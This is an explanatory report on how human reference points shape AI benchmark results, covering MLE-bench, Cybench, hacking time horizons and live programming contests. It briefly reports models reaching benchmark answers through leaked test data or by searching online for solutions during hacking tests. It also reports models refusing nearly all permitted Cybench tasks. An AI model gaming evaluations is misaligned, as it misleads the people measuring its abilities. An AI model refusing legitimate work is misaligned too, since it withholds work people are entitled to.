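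In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined the available studies of c, a proposed general factor of group intelligence. They found a correlation of 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) between c and performance on separate tasks. The correlation for members' average IQ was 0.06, but this came from only five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had averaged 0.28. Every attempt to reproduce c by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part.

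The largest analysis from that circle, Riedl, Kim and colleagues' *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), found strong support for a general factor in 22 studies of 1,356 groups. How members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did. In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that the analysis left out published studies using other tests, most of which contradict its finding. Their own data, from only 29 groups, favoured two factors over one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley's *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), which also analysed 22 studies of 1,356 groups, concluded that collective memory, attention and reasoning are distinct components of a group's ability.

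Some groups may well have more general ability than others, but at a correlation of 0.26, that ability would account for only about 7% of the variation in performance on a new task. A team that excels at one kind of work could be ordinary at another, so evaluators need to test it on the work they want to compare.

### Jobs too large for one person

In all these experiments, one person could attempt the whole task alone, but much real work is too large for that. Suppose a project needs 10,000 hours of labour and is due in a year. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years, so their chance of meeting the deadline is zero, and Lorge and Solomon's first formula then gives zero for a group of any size. Ten people who divided the work could finish on time even if they spent half their hours on coordination. For such projects, the best expert in the world may be a weaker reference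 than a team of ordinary experts.

Science has moved towards teams. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers in these fields received, on average, 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

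This is evidence that teams produce more influential papers, but not more influence per person, because team papers receive fewer citations per author than solo papers. Scientists were not assigned to teams at random, so teams may attract better researchers and more money. Each extra author also brings colleagues who may cite the paper. Some of the growth must reflect work that one person could not do, such as running a large clinical trial, but citation counts don't measure how much.

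Larger teams also do a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as disruptive if later works cited it but not its sources, and as developing existing ideas if later works cited both. Small teams produced more disruptive work, and large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it can't be explained simply by original scientists preferring small groups. The measure depends on citation habits, and a paper with a long reference list has more chances to count as development. Even so, a laboratory of fifty is probably a stronger reference than a group of three for a large, well-defined project, and possibly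 a weaker one for finding a new direction.

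## What does a Kaggle medal in MLE-bench mean?

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle contests and counts how often their results would have earned a medal. How hard a medal is to win depends on how many teams entered, so the standard varies between contests. Agents also work under different conditions from the people who originally competed.

### How an agent gets its rank

To build *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI started with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests, excluded those run by Kaggle's users, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They kept contests with clear instructions, a score they could compute themselves, and test data that resembled the training data. They rated 22 contests as low in complexity, meaning they estimated an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They estimated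 two to ten hours for the 38 medium-complexity contests and more than ten for the 15 high-complexity ones.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the training data (usually 10%), which comes with answers. The agent trains a model on the rest and submits a file of predictions, which a program scores with the contest's own measure. The program then finds where that score would have ranked on a mid-2024 copy of the contest's private leaderboard. This leaderboard is Kaggle's final ranking, based on test data on which entrants got no feedback during the contest. In many of the 75 contests, the agent is therefore ranked against people who were scored on a different test set.

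### From rank to medal

Kaggle's medal thresholds become stricter as the field grows. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% win at least bronze and the top 20% at least silver. With 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 win at least bronze and the top 50 at least silver. With 1,000 or more, the cutoffs are the top 10% for bronze and the top 5% for silver. Gold goes to the top 10% when there are fewer than 100 teams and to the top ten teams when there are 100 to 249. In larger contests, it goes to the top ten plus one more for every 500 teams.

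| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | top 36 (40%) | top 18 (20%) | top 9 (10%) |
| 200 | top 80 (40%) | top 40 (20%) | top 10 (5%) |
| 500 | top 100 (20%) | top 50 (10%) | top 11 (2.2%) |
| 1,000 | top 100 (10%) | top 50 (5%) | top 12 (1.2%) |
| 5,000 | top 500 (10%) | top 250 (5%) | top 20 (0.4%) |

If teams' scores follow a bell curve, a bronze medal among 90 teams requires a score 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, while a gold among 5,000 requires 2.65. MLE-bench's main result is the share of attempts that win any medal, so the two count equally.

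Tied scores can also change what a medal requires. In one of the 22 low-complexity contests, which asks for a program that spots cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect score, according to *MLE-World* (2026). An entry that scores 0.99996 out of 1 earns no medal, because bronze, silver and gold all require a perfect score.

### What would a random team win?

The best agent in the original tests was OpenAI's model o1-preview running in AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to write, test and improve its solutions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median human entry in 29.4%. Chan and colleagues do not report how often an ordinary entrant would have won a medal, but the medal thresholds imply that a team picked at random from the leaderboard has a 40% chance in a small contest and a 10% chance in a large one.

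The 17 contests in *MLE-World* had between 50 and 4,539 teams, and ten had more than 1,000. A random team's chance of a medal, averaged over all 17, is about 19.5%. Even if the other five low-complexity contests were all small, the average for the 22 would rise only to 24%. On these contests, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts, clearly more than a random team would. A random team's chance is lowest in large contests, at 10%. o1-preview won medals in 8.8% of attempts on the medium-complexity contests, which is below that minimum, and in 10.0% on the high-complexity ones, which equals it.

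Across all 75 contests, a random team's medal rate must be at least 12%. It would match o1-preview's 16.9% if the 58 contests outside *MLE-World*'s list averaged about 16%, which is quite possible. O1-preview's result, the headline of 2024, was therefore roughly what a random entrant would achieve, and many Kaggle entrants are probably beginners.

The agent, though, was more likely than a random team to do either very well or badly. A random team beats the median half the time by definition, but o1-preview did so much less often, partly because 17% of its attempts produced no valid entry. Yet 9.4% of its attempts reached gold, compared with about 3% for a random team in the 17 contests. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where well-known methods work but struggled to recover from their mistakes. The 16.9% medal rate was good evidence that an agent could reach the top of some leaderboards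 in a day, but not that it was better than the average competitor.

More attempts helped. Chan and colleagues ran each contest n times, counted the c runs that won a medal, and calculated the chance that at least one of k runs would win:

pass@k = average over contests of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With eight attempts, o1-preview's rate rose to 34.1%. If each attempt had an independent 16.9% chance in every contest, eight attempts would have produced a medal in 77% of contests. The actual rate was lower because the agent mostly won medals in the same contests each time and kept failing at the others. The 34.1% rate also depends on picking the best of the eight entries after seeing the final results, which no Kaggle competitor can do.

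A single small contest can change the medal rate a lot. *MLE-World* reports 306 entries by six versions of an agent, of which 67 (22%) won medals, slightly above the 19.5% expected of a randomly chosen team. Seventeen of the medals, all gold, came from an insult-detection contest with only 50 teams. Without that contest, the agents' rate would be 17% and the random team's 18%. The six versions beat between 37% and 47% of teams on average, so all of them were a little worse than a typical team. The version that beat the most teams won half as many golds as the one that beat the fewest.

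### Scores in 2026

*mle bench*, the benchmark's public code repository, includes a leaderboard of agents. Among its entries up to mid-February, the highest score is 77.8%, by Disarray, an agent that combines several companies' models. Its developers declared that it had used leaked test answers. Among those entries, the best score without such a declaration is 61.3%, shared by two agents. One of them, MLEvolve, won medals in 80.3% of attempts at low-complexity contests, 57.9% at medium-complexity ones and 42.2% at high-complexity ones. Agents added later that month scored slightly higher, up to 64.4%.

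The overall medal rate of 61.3% is higher than a random team would achieve even if all 75 contests were small. An entrant who wins medals in more than half of large contests must typically finish in the top 10%, so these agents look like strong Kaggle competitors if the archived contests are a fair test. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

The repository lists four contests in which files that agents can read reveal the answers or come close to it. In one, agents predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and the data include a field for the giver's username. These four contests could add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, about a third of Disarray's 16-point lead. The rest of the lead may come from other uses of the test answers or from a better agent. Since the leaderboard relies on developers to declare leaks,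 undeclared leaks may have raised other scores too. OpenAI plans to fix the known problems in a second version of the benchmark.

Later results are hard to compare with earlier ones. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%, but counts a contest if any of three runs earned a medal. Its agent had already won medals in 35 contests within four hours. *MLExpert* (2026) tested small models on the low-complexity contests. One of them, Nex-N2.5-mini, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It won medals in 47.0% of attempts, compared with 34.3% for o1-preview two years earlier. Its rate was only 36.4% when it ran in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding program, so the score depends heavily on the software around the model.

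### Seventy-five medals in a career

Chan and colleagues compare the benchmark's ceiling, a medal in every contest, to the achievements of the very best human competitors. They note that only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests by October 2024. Winning a medal in all 75 of the benchmark's contests would be harder than what those nine people did. People choose contests that suit them, and their career totals leave out every contest in which they won nothing. The agent has to enter all 75 and is compared with different leaders in each, including specialists in medical imaging, birdsong and old Japanese handwriting.

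However, the number nine is also small because few people have time to enter many contests. *Stranded Credentials* (2026), a study of online reputations, counted 197,561 participants across 214 Kaggle contests that ended between 2018 and 2025. They entered an average of 2.3 of these contests each. Even a very talented person would need more than six years to complete 75 three-month contests, three at a time, whereas copies of an agent can attempt all 75 on the same day.

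A similar problem affects the comparison with Kaggle Grandmasters. The Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. But even a random team would win perhaps one or two golds if it entered 75 contests. A better reference would be how often strong competitors win a medal, counting every contest they enter. Researchers could calculate this from Kaggle's public archive, though it would still cover only contests that the competitors chose to enter.

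### A day's work, with hindsight

Several of the benchmark's rules put agents at a disadvantage, including the time limit. Agents have 24 hours, while people often have weeks or months. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The gap in working time is smaller than the gap in deadlines, since a person who spends an hour on a contest every evening for three weeks works only 21 hours.

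People also get more feedback. Many Kaggle contests allow up to five entries a day, each scored on the public leaderboard, so a team could make around 450 scored attempts in three months. In MLE-bench, agents learn only whether a file is valid. The extra feedback helps people, but they sometimes tune their entries so closely to the public leaderboard that they do worse on the private one. Failed attempts also count differently. A person who downloads the data and gives up never appears on the leaderboard, but an agent that produces no valid entry counts as having failed. *Praxist* (2026), which evaluates an agent on all 75 contests, likewise counts a missing score as no medal.

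Agents have a great advantage over the original competitors because they attempt the contests later. Some of the contests date from 2013, and today's agents can use software and pretrained models that did not exist then. Many winners have published their methods, and Kaggle's discussion pages are probably in the training data of most large models. Agents can also learn from other old contests, as people do. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes an agent, ML-Master 2.0, that first practised on 407 Kaggle contests outside the benchmark, which is more than almost anyone has worked through.

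Some of the fields of human competitors may also have been weaker than the word "medal" suggests. MLE-bench applies medal thresholds to all 75 of its contests, including those in which Kaggle gave no medals. According to *Stranded Credentials*, only 460 of the 11,930 contests in Kaggle's archive were eligible for medals. MLE-bench's contests were chosen more carefully than a random sample of that archive, but they include two rounds of the Tabular Playground Series, which Kaggle runs mainly for practice. Strong competitors have less reason to enter such contests or to spend months on them.

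### Remembered answers

Chan and colleagues looked for signs that the models were remembering solutions. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest by calculating the probability it gave to the words of the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the contests came from. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. A program that compared medal-winning code with the 50 leading public solutions to each contest found no copying.

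These checks make crude copying by GPT-4o unlikely. But the rewritten description of a contest about molecules still names the quantity to predict and all the data files, so a model that knew the contest could easily recognise it. It is also hard to detect when a model reuses the general idea behind a winning solution without its code. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee for later models, which could learn from two more years of online discussion, including discussion of MLE-bench itself.

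The 2024 agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled in more recent ones. This could be because their training data contained less about recent contests, because the human competitors in those contests also had modern tools, or because the contests were harder. If either of the first two explanations is right, the older medals overstate how well an agent would do in a new contest.

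### The same leaderboard with a different test

Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, examined whether the changed test sets matter. They scored six combinations of agent and model on 15 low-complexity contests that still accept late entries, using both MLE-bench's test sets and Kaggle's own. Out of a possible 90 medals, the six combinations won 18 on MLE-bench's test sets and nine on Kaggle's. The same combination won a medal in the same contest on both test sets in only three cases.

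Each agent had only one run, so some of this is chance. But chance can also inflate a medal rate, because an agent that usually finishes just below the threshold will gain more medals by luck than it loses. Some of the new test sets are tiny. The one for a contest on kidney images has three samples, and the one for a contest on reading ancient scrolls has one. In at least three contests, according to the repository, the top score and the median are also very close, so a slight change in the test could move an entry past hundreds of teams.

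Kulibaba and colleagues also tested the agents on 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, again using Kaggle's own scoring. No agent won a medal, and the best one beat only 14% of human entrants. These agents had six hours and mostly ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents could do. The best of the same agents beat 47.6% of entrants in the older contests, which suggests how much those contests inflated the agents' results.

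### Medals in live contests

Live contests remove most of these doubts, because nobody has published the solution and everyone faces the same test. People working with agents have done very well in them. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes finishing 93rd out of more than 6,000 teams in a three-month contest on the geology of oil wells. Agents wrote essentially all of the code, while Lukyanenko decided what to try. In *i stopped coding for 11 weeks and still placed 3rd on kaggle*, darragh describes exchanging about 277,000 messages with agents during a contest in early 2026, some of them about other projects. About 10,600 of the messages came from darragh, who concentrated on checking quality and setting the workflow. NVIDIA reports that a person won first place in Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest by guiding several AI models to build 850 predictive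 models and combine the best 150.

There is much less evidence about agents that work alone. *CoMind* (2025) reports results from eight contests that were still running, in which an agent produced the predictions and its developers uploaded them. In one contest, on Chinese property, the agent ranked 43rd out of 437 teams, which would earn silver under Kaggle's thresholds if the contest gave medals. The agent could read the code and discussion that other entrants had shared, as human competitors can.

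Live contests have a different weakness as a human reference. If Lukyanenko and darragh are typical of serious competitors in 2026, an agent that enters alone competes largely against people who use similar agents. A medal would then show that the agent can match them without human guidance, which is harder than beating the unaided competitors of 2015. Old leaderboards better record what people could do without AI, but solutions to those contests have been public for years.

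## What does a first-solve time in Cybench mean?

Cybench uses teams' first-solve times only to grade the difficulty of its hacking tasks, whereas a Kaggle medal ranks an agent's result against people's on a leaderboard. Cybench doesn't compare the agent's time with the teams', so an agent that solves a task with a first-solve time of seven hours may have taken ten minutes or ten hours.

### Forty tasks and four clocks

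*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag contests for professionals, held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen tasks involve cryptography and eight involve web security. The rest involve reverse engineering, forensics, exploiting flaws in programs, and miscellaneous puzzles. First-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, which is 747 times as long.

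A first-solve time reflects what competitors did in a contest, whereas other hacking benchmarks often rely on the points that organisers assign to tasks beforehand, which are only a guess at difficulty. Competitors had good reason to hurry, since the first team to solve a task may earn extra points, a prize or prestige. First-solve times are also free, while paying five professionals $60 an hour to spend 25 hours each on the hardest task would cost $7,500.

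The contests kept different records, so Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the times in several ways.

| Contest | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first-solve time | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box (Cyber Apocalypse 2024) | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among eight teams | Start of contest |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements | Release of the task |
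| Glacier (2023) | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements | Start of contest |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Organisers' announcements | Start of contest for one task, inferred release for the other |

Hack The Box's website did not list first solves, but it did show when a given team had solved each task. Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every task, copied their times by hand, subtracted the start of the contest, and took the earliest of the eight for each task. They also assumed that all the tasks were released at the start, because they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Any of the other 4,485 teams could have been faster on a given task. A team of cryptographers, for example, might have solved one task first but failed to solve others, and its time would not count. A recorded time is too long if a team outside the eight solved the task sooner or if the task was released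 after the start.

The two HKCert times are rougher still. Cybench lists a first-solve time of 32 minutes for Back to the Past because the organisers announced 32 minutes into the contest that ten teams had solved it. The first of those teams must have finished earlier. The announcement for the other task, MOTP, came after 4 hours 52 minutes. The organisers had released a second batch of tasks at the four-hour mark without saying which ones were in it. Zhang and colleagues inferred that MOTP was in that batch because the organisers had rated it as easy, so they gave it a time of 52 minutes. If it was released at the start, the figure would be 4 hours 52 minutes.

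That inference affected a published result. In 2024, MOTP was the hardest task that GPT-4o solved when guided through the steps, so the "52 minutes" listed for GPT-4o in the results depends on which batch MOTP was in. Zhang and colleagues warn that times from different contests are hard to compare.

### Racing and waiting

Two errors affect first-solve times, in opposite directions. The first comes from racing. In the earlier example, the fastest of 1,000 entrants solved a four-hour task in ten minutes. Skill makes a large difference even without a race. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), experts took an average of 37 minutes to solve one contest task, intermediates 1.7 hours, and beginners 3 hours. The groups were small and varied a lot, but a fivefold gap between experts and beginners is plausible.

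The number of serious competitors is harder to estimate. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that 8,129 teams registered for the next year's Cyber Apocalypse, but only 3,994 solved at least one task. The teams averaged 2.3 players, and players can share a task, so a first-solve time of 20 minutes may represent 40 or more person-minutes of work.

The second error is that first-solve times include waiting. A contest offers many tasks at once, and a small team cannot start them all immediately. If the team opens a task ten hours into the contest and solves it in one hour, the recorded time is 11 hours. The clock also keeps running while people eat, sleep or work on something else. METR, by contrast, tries to record only the time people spend on the task itself.

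Waiting adds more to the first-solve time when fewer teams can solve the task. Suppose a task takes every capable team two hours, and each team starts it at a random moment in the first 16 hours. With 100 capable teams, the earliest will start after about 10 minutes on average, so the first-solve time will average about 2 hours 10 minutes. With eight, the earliest will start after about 1 hour 47 minutes on average, so the first-solve time will average about 3 hours 47 minutes. The Hack The Box times came from eight teams, so waiting may have lengthened them considerably.

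Racing should therefore shorten first-solve times most on easy tasks, which hundreds of teams can solve and someone will start at once. The few teams that can solve the hardest tasks may leave them until last, so waiting should add the most time there. If so, first-solve times understate the work in easy tasks and may overstate it in the hardest, which would make the gap between them look larger than it is.

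### From 11 minutes to nearly everything

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. Without guidance, none of them solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. Of the tasks at or below that level, 73% were solved by at least one model. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks. First-solve time predicted well which tasks those models could solve, even though it is an incomplete measure of human effort.

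The 11-minute ceiling partly reflected the test conditions. In the main test, agents had one attempt of at most 15 steps and could see only the original instructions and the last three steps. With guiding questions, a more flexible terminal and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first-solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes. Headlines about AI matching "11 minutes" of human work were also misleading because that was the time of the quickest team in a large contest. An ordinary security professional would probably have taken much longer.

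Models have since passed that ceiling. Top scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the benchmark's hard variant, at $1.16 per solved task.

Some newer models score far lower because they refuse to attempt the tasks. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and scored 9.4%, so it solved every task it agreed to try. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. A low Cybench score in 2026 may therefore reflect a company's safety rules more than its model's ability. High scores are also becoming less useful. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 David Slater, a co-founder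 of the security firm Armadin, had dismissed the public hacking benchmarks as "useless" after the firm's agents beat all of them within four weeks.

Memorized solutions may account for some of the rise. In 2024, nearly all the tasks the models solved had come out after their training data ended. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained since then may have been trained on published solutions to all 40 tasks. Models may also look up solutions during a test. Sean Peters, a software engineer, caught several doing this in a study of hacking tasks and then restricted their internet access.

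The leaderboard on Cybench's website also lists the longest first-solve time among the tasks each model has solved. For a model that solves nearly everything, this will be at or near 24 hours 54 minutes. This does not mean the model can do 25 hours of human work, because the figure comes from a single solved task and nobody knows how many of those hours the first team to solve it spent working on it.

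### Six minutes or an hour?

First-solve times have more influence when evaluators use them to calculate time horizons. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from one-line terminal commands to the whole of Cybench. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes, compared with the 60 minutes or so that METR had found for software engineering. Horizons doubled roughly every five months in Peters's data and every seven in METR's.

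Of the five benchmarks, only Cybench had human times from competitors. Peters estimated the times for the other four, often with help from an AI model, and used Cybench tasks as reference points for the two other sets of contest tasks. Any bias in the first-solve times could therefore affect 190 of the 552 tasks, including all the long ones. A commenter on the post pointed out that first-solve times reflect the fastest team, not a typical expert. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low horizon.

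Other reasons are possible. Hacking tasks may be harder for AI than programming tasks of the same length, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt and leave little clue as to why. Peters's agents had one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls on the harder benchmarks. Few tasks took longer than ten minutes. The small model o4-mini also finished slightly ahead of the larger o3, which Peters attributed mainly to chance.

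That same spring, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* used a different human reference, results from Cyber Apocalypse 2025, and found that AI could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. This horizon is ten times Peters's, for AI systems of about the same age. But the paper's chart is labelled as using the top 1% of teams, which would be 40 to 80 teams depending on whether teams that solved nothing are included. The typical member of such a group is much stronger than the typical entrant. The AI agents also came from teams that had prepared them for competition, so they probably performed better than Peters's simple ones.

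### What changes if every time is wrong by the same factor?

Suppose first-solve times are always a tenth of what a professional would need. A model's estimated time horizon would then also be a tenth of its true value, so a horizon of one hour would appear as six minutes. This follows from METR's formula, in which a model's chance of success depends only on log h − log t, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the human time for the task. Dividing t by a constant c lowers log t by log c for every task. The model's successes and failures stay the same, so the fitted curve shifts without changing shape. Log h therefore also falls by log c, and the horizon becomes h/c.

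The growth rate does not change. If horizons double every D months, the horizon after m months is:

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/D)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start. Dividing every human time by c changes h₀ to h₀/c but does not change D. An evaluator with badly biased times could therefore still measure the pace of progress correctly, as long as the bias is the same for short and long tasks.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level would still be wrong, by D × log₂(c) months. With a doubling time (D) of five months and a tenfold error (c), that is about 17 months. If the true horizon was an hour, a forecast of when AI could manage a day's hacking that used the six-minute figure would be about that much too late.

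The argument fails if the bias varies with the length of the task, as racing and waiting suggest it does. If a professional's time is proportional to the first-solve time raised to some power b, the doubling time in professional hours is D/b. When b is one half, a hundredfold range of first-solve times shrinks to a tenfold range of professional times, and a five-month doubling time becomes ten months.

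### Ten professionals and the same benchmarks

Peters and Jack Payne later repeated the study with a better human reference. In an update, Peters said they planned to pay for professional time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where available. They also planned to test each model several times and add tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which published the results in 2026.

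Lyptus used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, including Cybench, and ten professionals calibrated the times. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Manifund's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, the page for one of the grants that funded the work, puts spending on the professionals at about $10,000. At $60 an hour, that would buy about 170 hours, or 35 minutes per task, so many of the longer times must be estimates unless the professionals were paid very little.

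A horizon of 3.1 hours is 31 times Peters's six minutes, but only part of the increase can come from the new reference. The models were eight to ten months newer, which at a doubling time of five to six months would multiply the horizon by about three or four. That leaves a factor of roughly 8 to 12 for everything else, including the new reference, the different tasks and the amount of computing allowed. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's computing limit from two million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

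Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the two models' horizons across the studies would remove the effect of progress, but not of the other changes. The ratio of professional time to first-solve time for each Cybench task would be a better check, and researchers could calculate it from the data Lyptus has put online. For now, the ranges of human times give a rough idea. The Lyptus ranges come from a secondhand summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so they need some caution.

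| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 1 s to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash (turning English into commands) | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18.3 min |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' contest) | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 min to 41.3 min |
| NYU CTF (university contest) | 2 min to 6 h | 35.4 min to 6.8 h |
| Cybench | 2 min to 25 h | 37.4 min to 6.3 h |

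First-solve times for Cybench tasks range from 2 minutes to 25 hours, a 747-fold spread, while professional times range from 37 minutes to about six hours, a tenfold spread. No single factor therefore converts one into the other. Racing would shorten the shortest first-solve times and waiting would lengthen the longest, which is consistent with this difference.

The range could also be narrower because Lyptus used fewer tasks than Peters and may have left out the easiest and hardest, or because people who estimate times tend to avoid extremes. The longest times in Lyptus's four hardest benchmarks all fall between 4.6 and 6.8 hours, which may mean that the professionals were reluctant to estimate more than a working day for any task.

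The new times also seem to have changed the measured growth rate. Peters found a doubling time of about five months for models released since 2019, while Lyptus found 9.8 months for the same starting year. Progress has sped up, with a doubling time of 5.7 months for Lyptus's models since 2024. Adding newer models should therefore have shortened the long-run figure, but it nearly doubled. The most likely reason is that the short tasks, which determine the horizons of old models, received much longer human times. Peters's trend implies that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of well under a second, while Lyptus's chart puts it at about 30 seconds. The change of tasks may also have contributed, but the two studies give reason not to assume that errors in human times will cancel out in the growth rate.

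### The AI Security Institute's clock

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the time a security expert would need instead of contest times. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), experts had been timed completing just over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest were expert estimates. This approach should give a reference closer to a working professional's time, although AISI accepts that the estimates could be too high or too low and that different experts might have been faster or slower.

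AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% used by Peters and Lyptus. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 16 minutes. If success falls with task length as METR found for models in early 2025, that corresponds to about an hour at 50%. The models with six-minute horizons in Peters's study were three to five months older, which accounts for a doubling at most. The remaining gap of at least fivefold again suggests that first-solve times made Peters's horizon too short, though AISI's tasks were different and its agents could use more compute.

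In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The two estimates use different tasks and separately timed experts, so their agreement is better evidence about the recent pace than either estimate alone, though many of the same models appear in both.

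Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have completed any of the six under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit so that scores remain comparable over time. Without it, the models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon.

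## How has AI done in live contests against human fields?

Live contests avoid the main problems with the archived contests behind MLE-bench and Cybench because the tasks are new and every entrant has the same deadline and judge. Another reason to enter them, according to Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), is that developers have no time to improve a model during a contest, so the result reflects what it could do when the contest began.

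Attempts made after a contest can mislead even when the model cannot have seen the answer. On 21 November 2026, 519 people competed in a two-hour contest on the programming site Codeforces, and only the winner solved problem E2, with ten minutes left. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes giving the problem to several AI models five days later. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12 minutes 31 seconds. But it had only this problem to solve, while the winner had seven and spent 39 minutes on E2 after finishing the rest. The testers also checked the program themselves instead of submitting it to Codeforces. They could check its answers only on small cases, so it might have failed the official tests.

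### Programmers competing alone

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites 12 people to each division of its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. According to AtCoder, the algorithm division takes the 12 with the most points from the previous year's top-level contests. Because a year of contests selects them from a much larger field, they are a stronger field than 12 entrants would normally be.

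The heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals sets one open-ended optimisation problem, and competitors try to write the highest-scoring program. In 2025 they had ten hours. OpenAI entered a model that worked without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* lists OpenAI as the sponsor. The model led for most of the contest, until the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Psyho's final score was 9.5% higher than the model's, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*. The model finished second, ahead of the other 11 people.

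OpenAI's system easily won the two-day heuristic final in July 2026, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required at least five minutes between submissions, closed submissions overnight, and used fresh test inputs for the final ranking.

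The algorithm final took place the next day, and contestants had seven hours to solve five problems with exact answers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the problems' values as 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved the third or fifth problem. The other three are worth 4,300 points in total, so the runner-up solved every problem that any finalist solved, and the AI would have beaten the finalists even if they had pooled their solutions.

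The system was a model run by a small program that let it use more computing power, and it had no internet access. AtCoder had announced both matches in advance, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat, whereas a company that enters contests privately can choose which results to publish.

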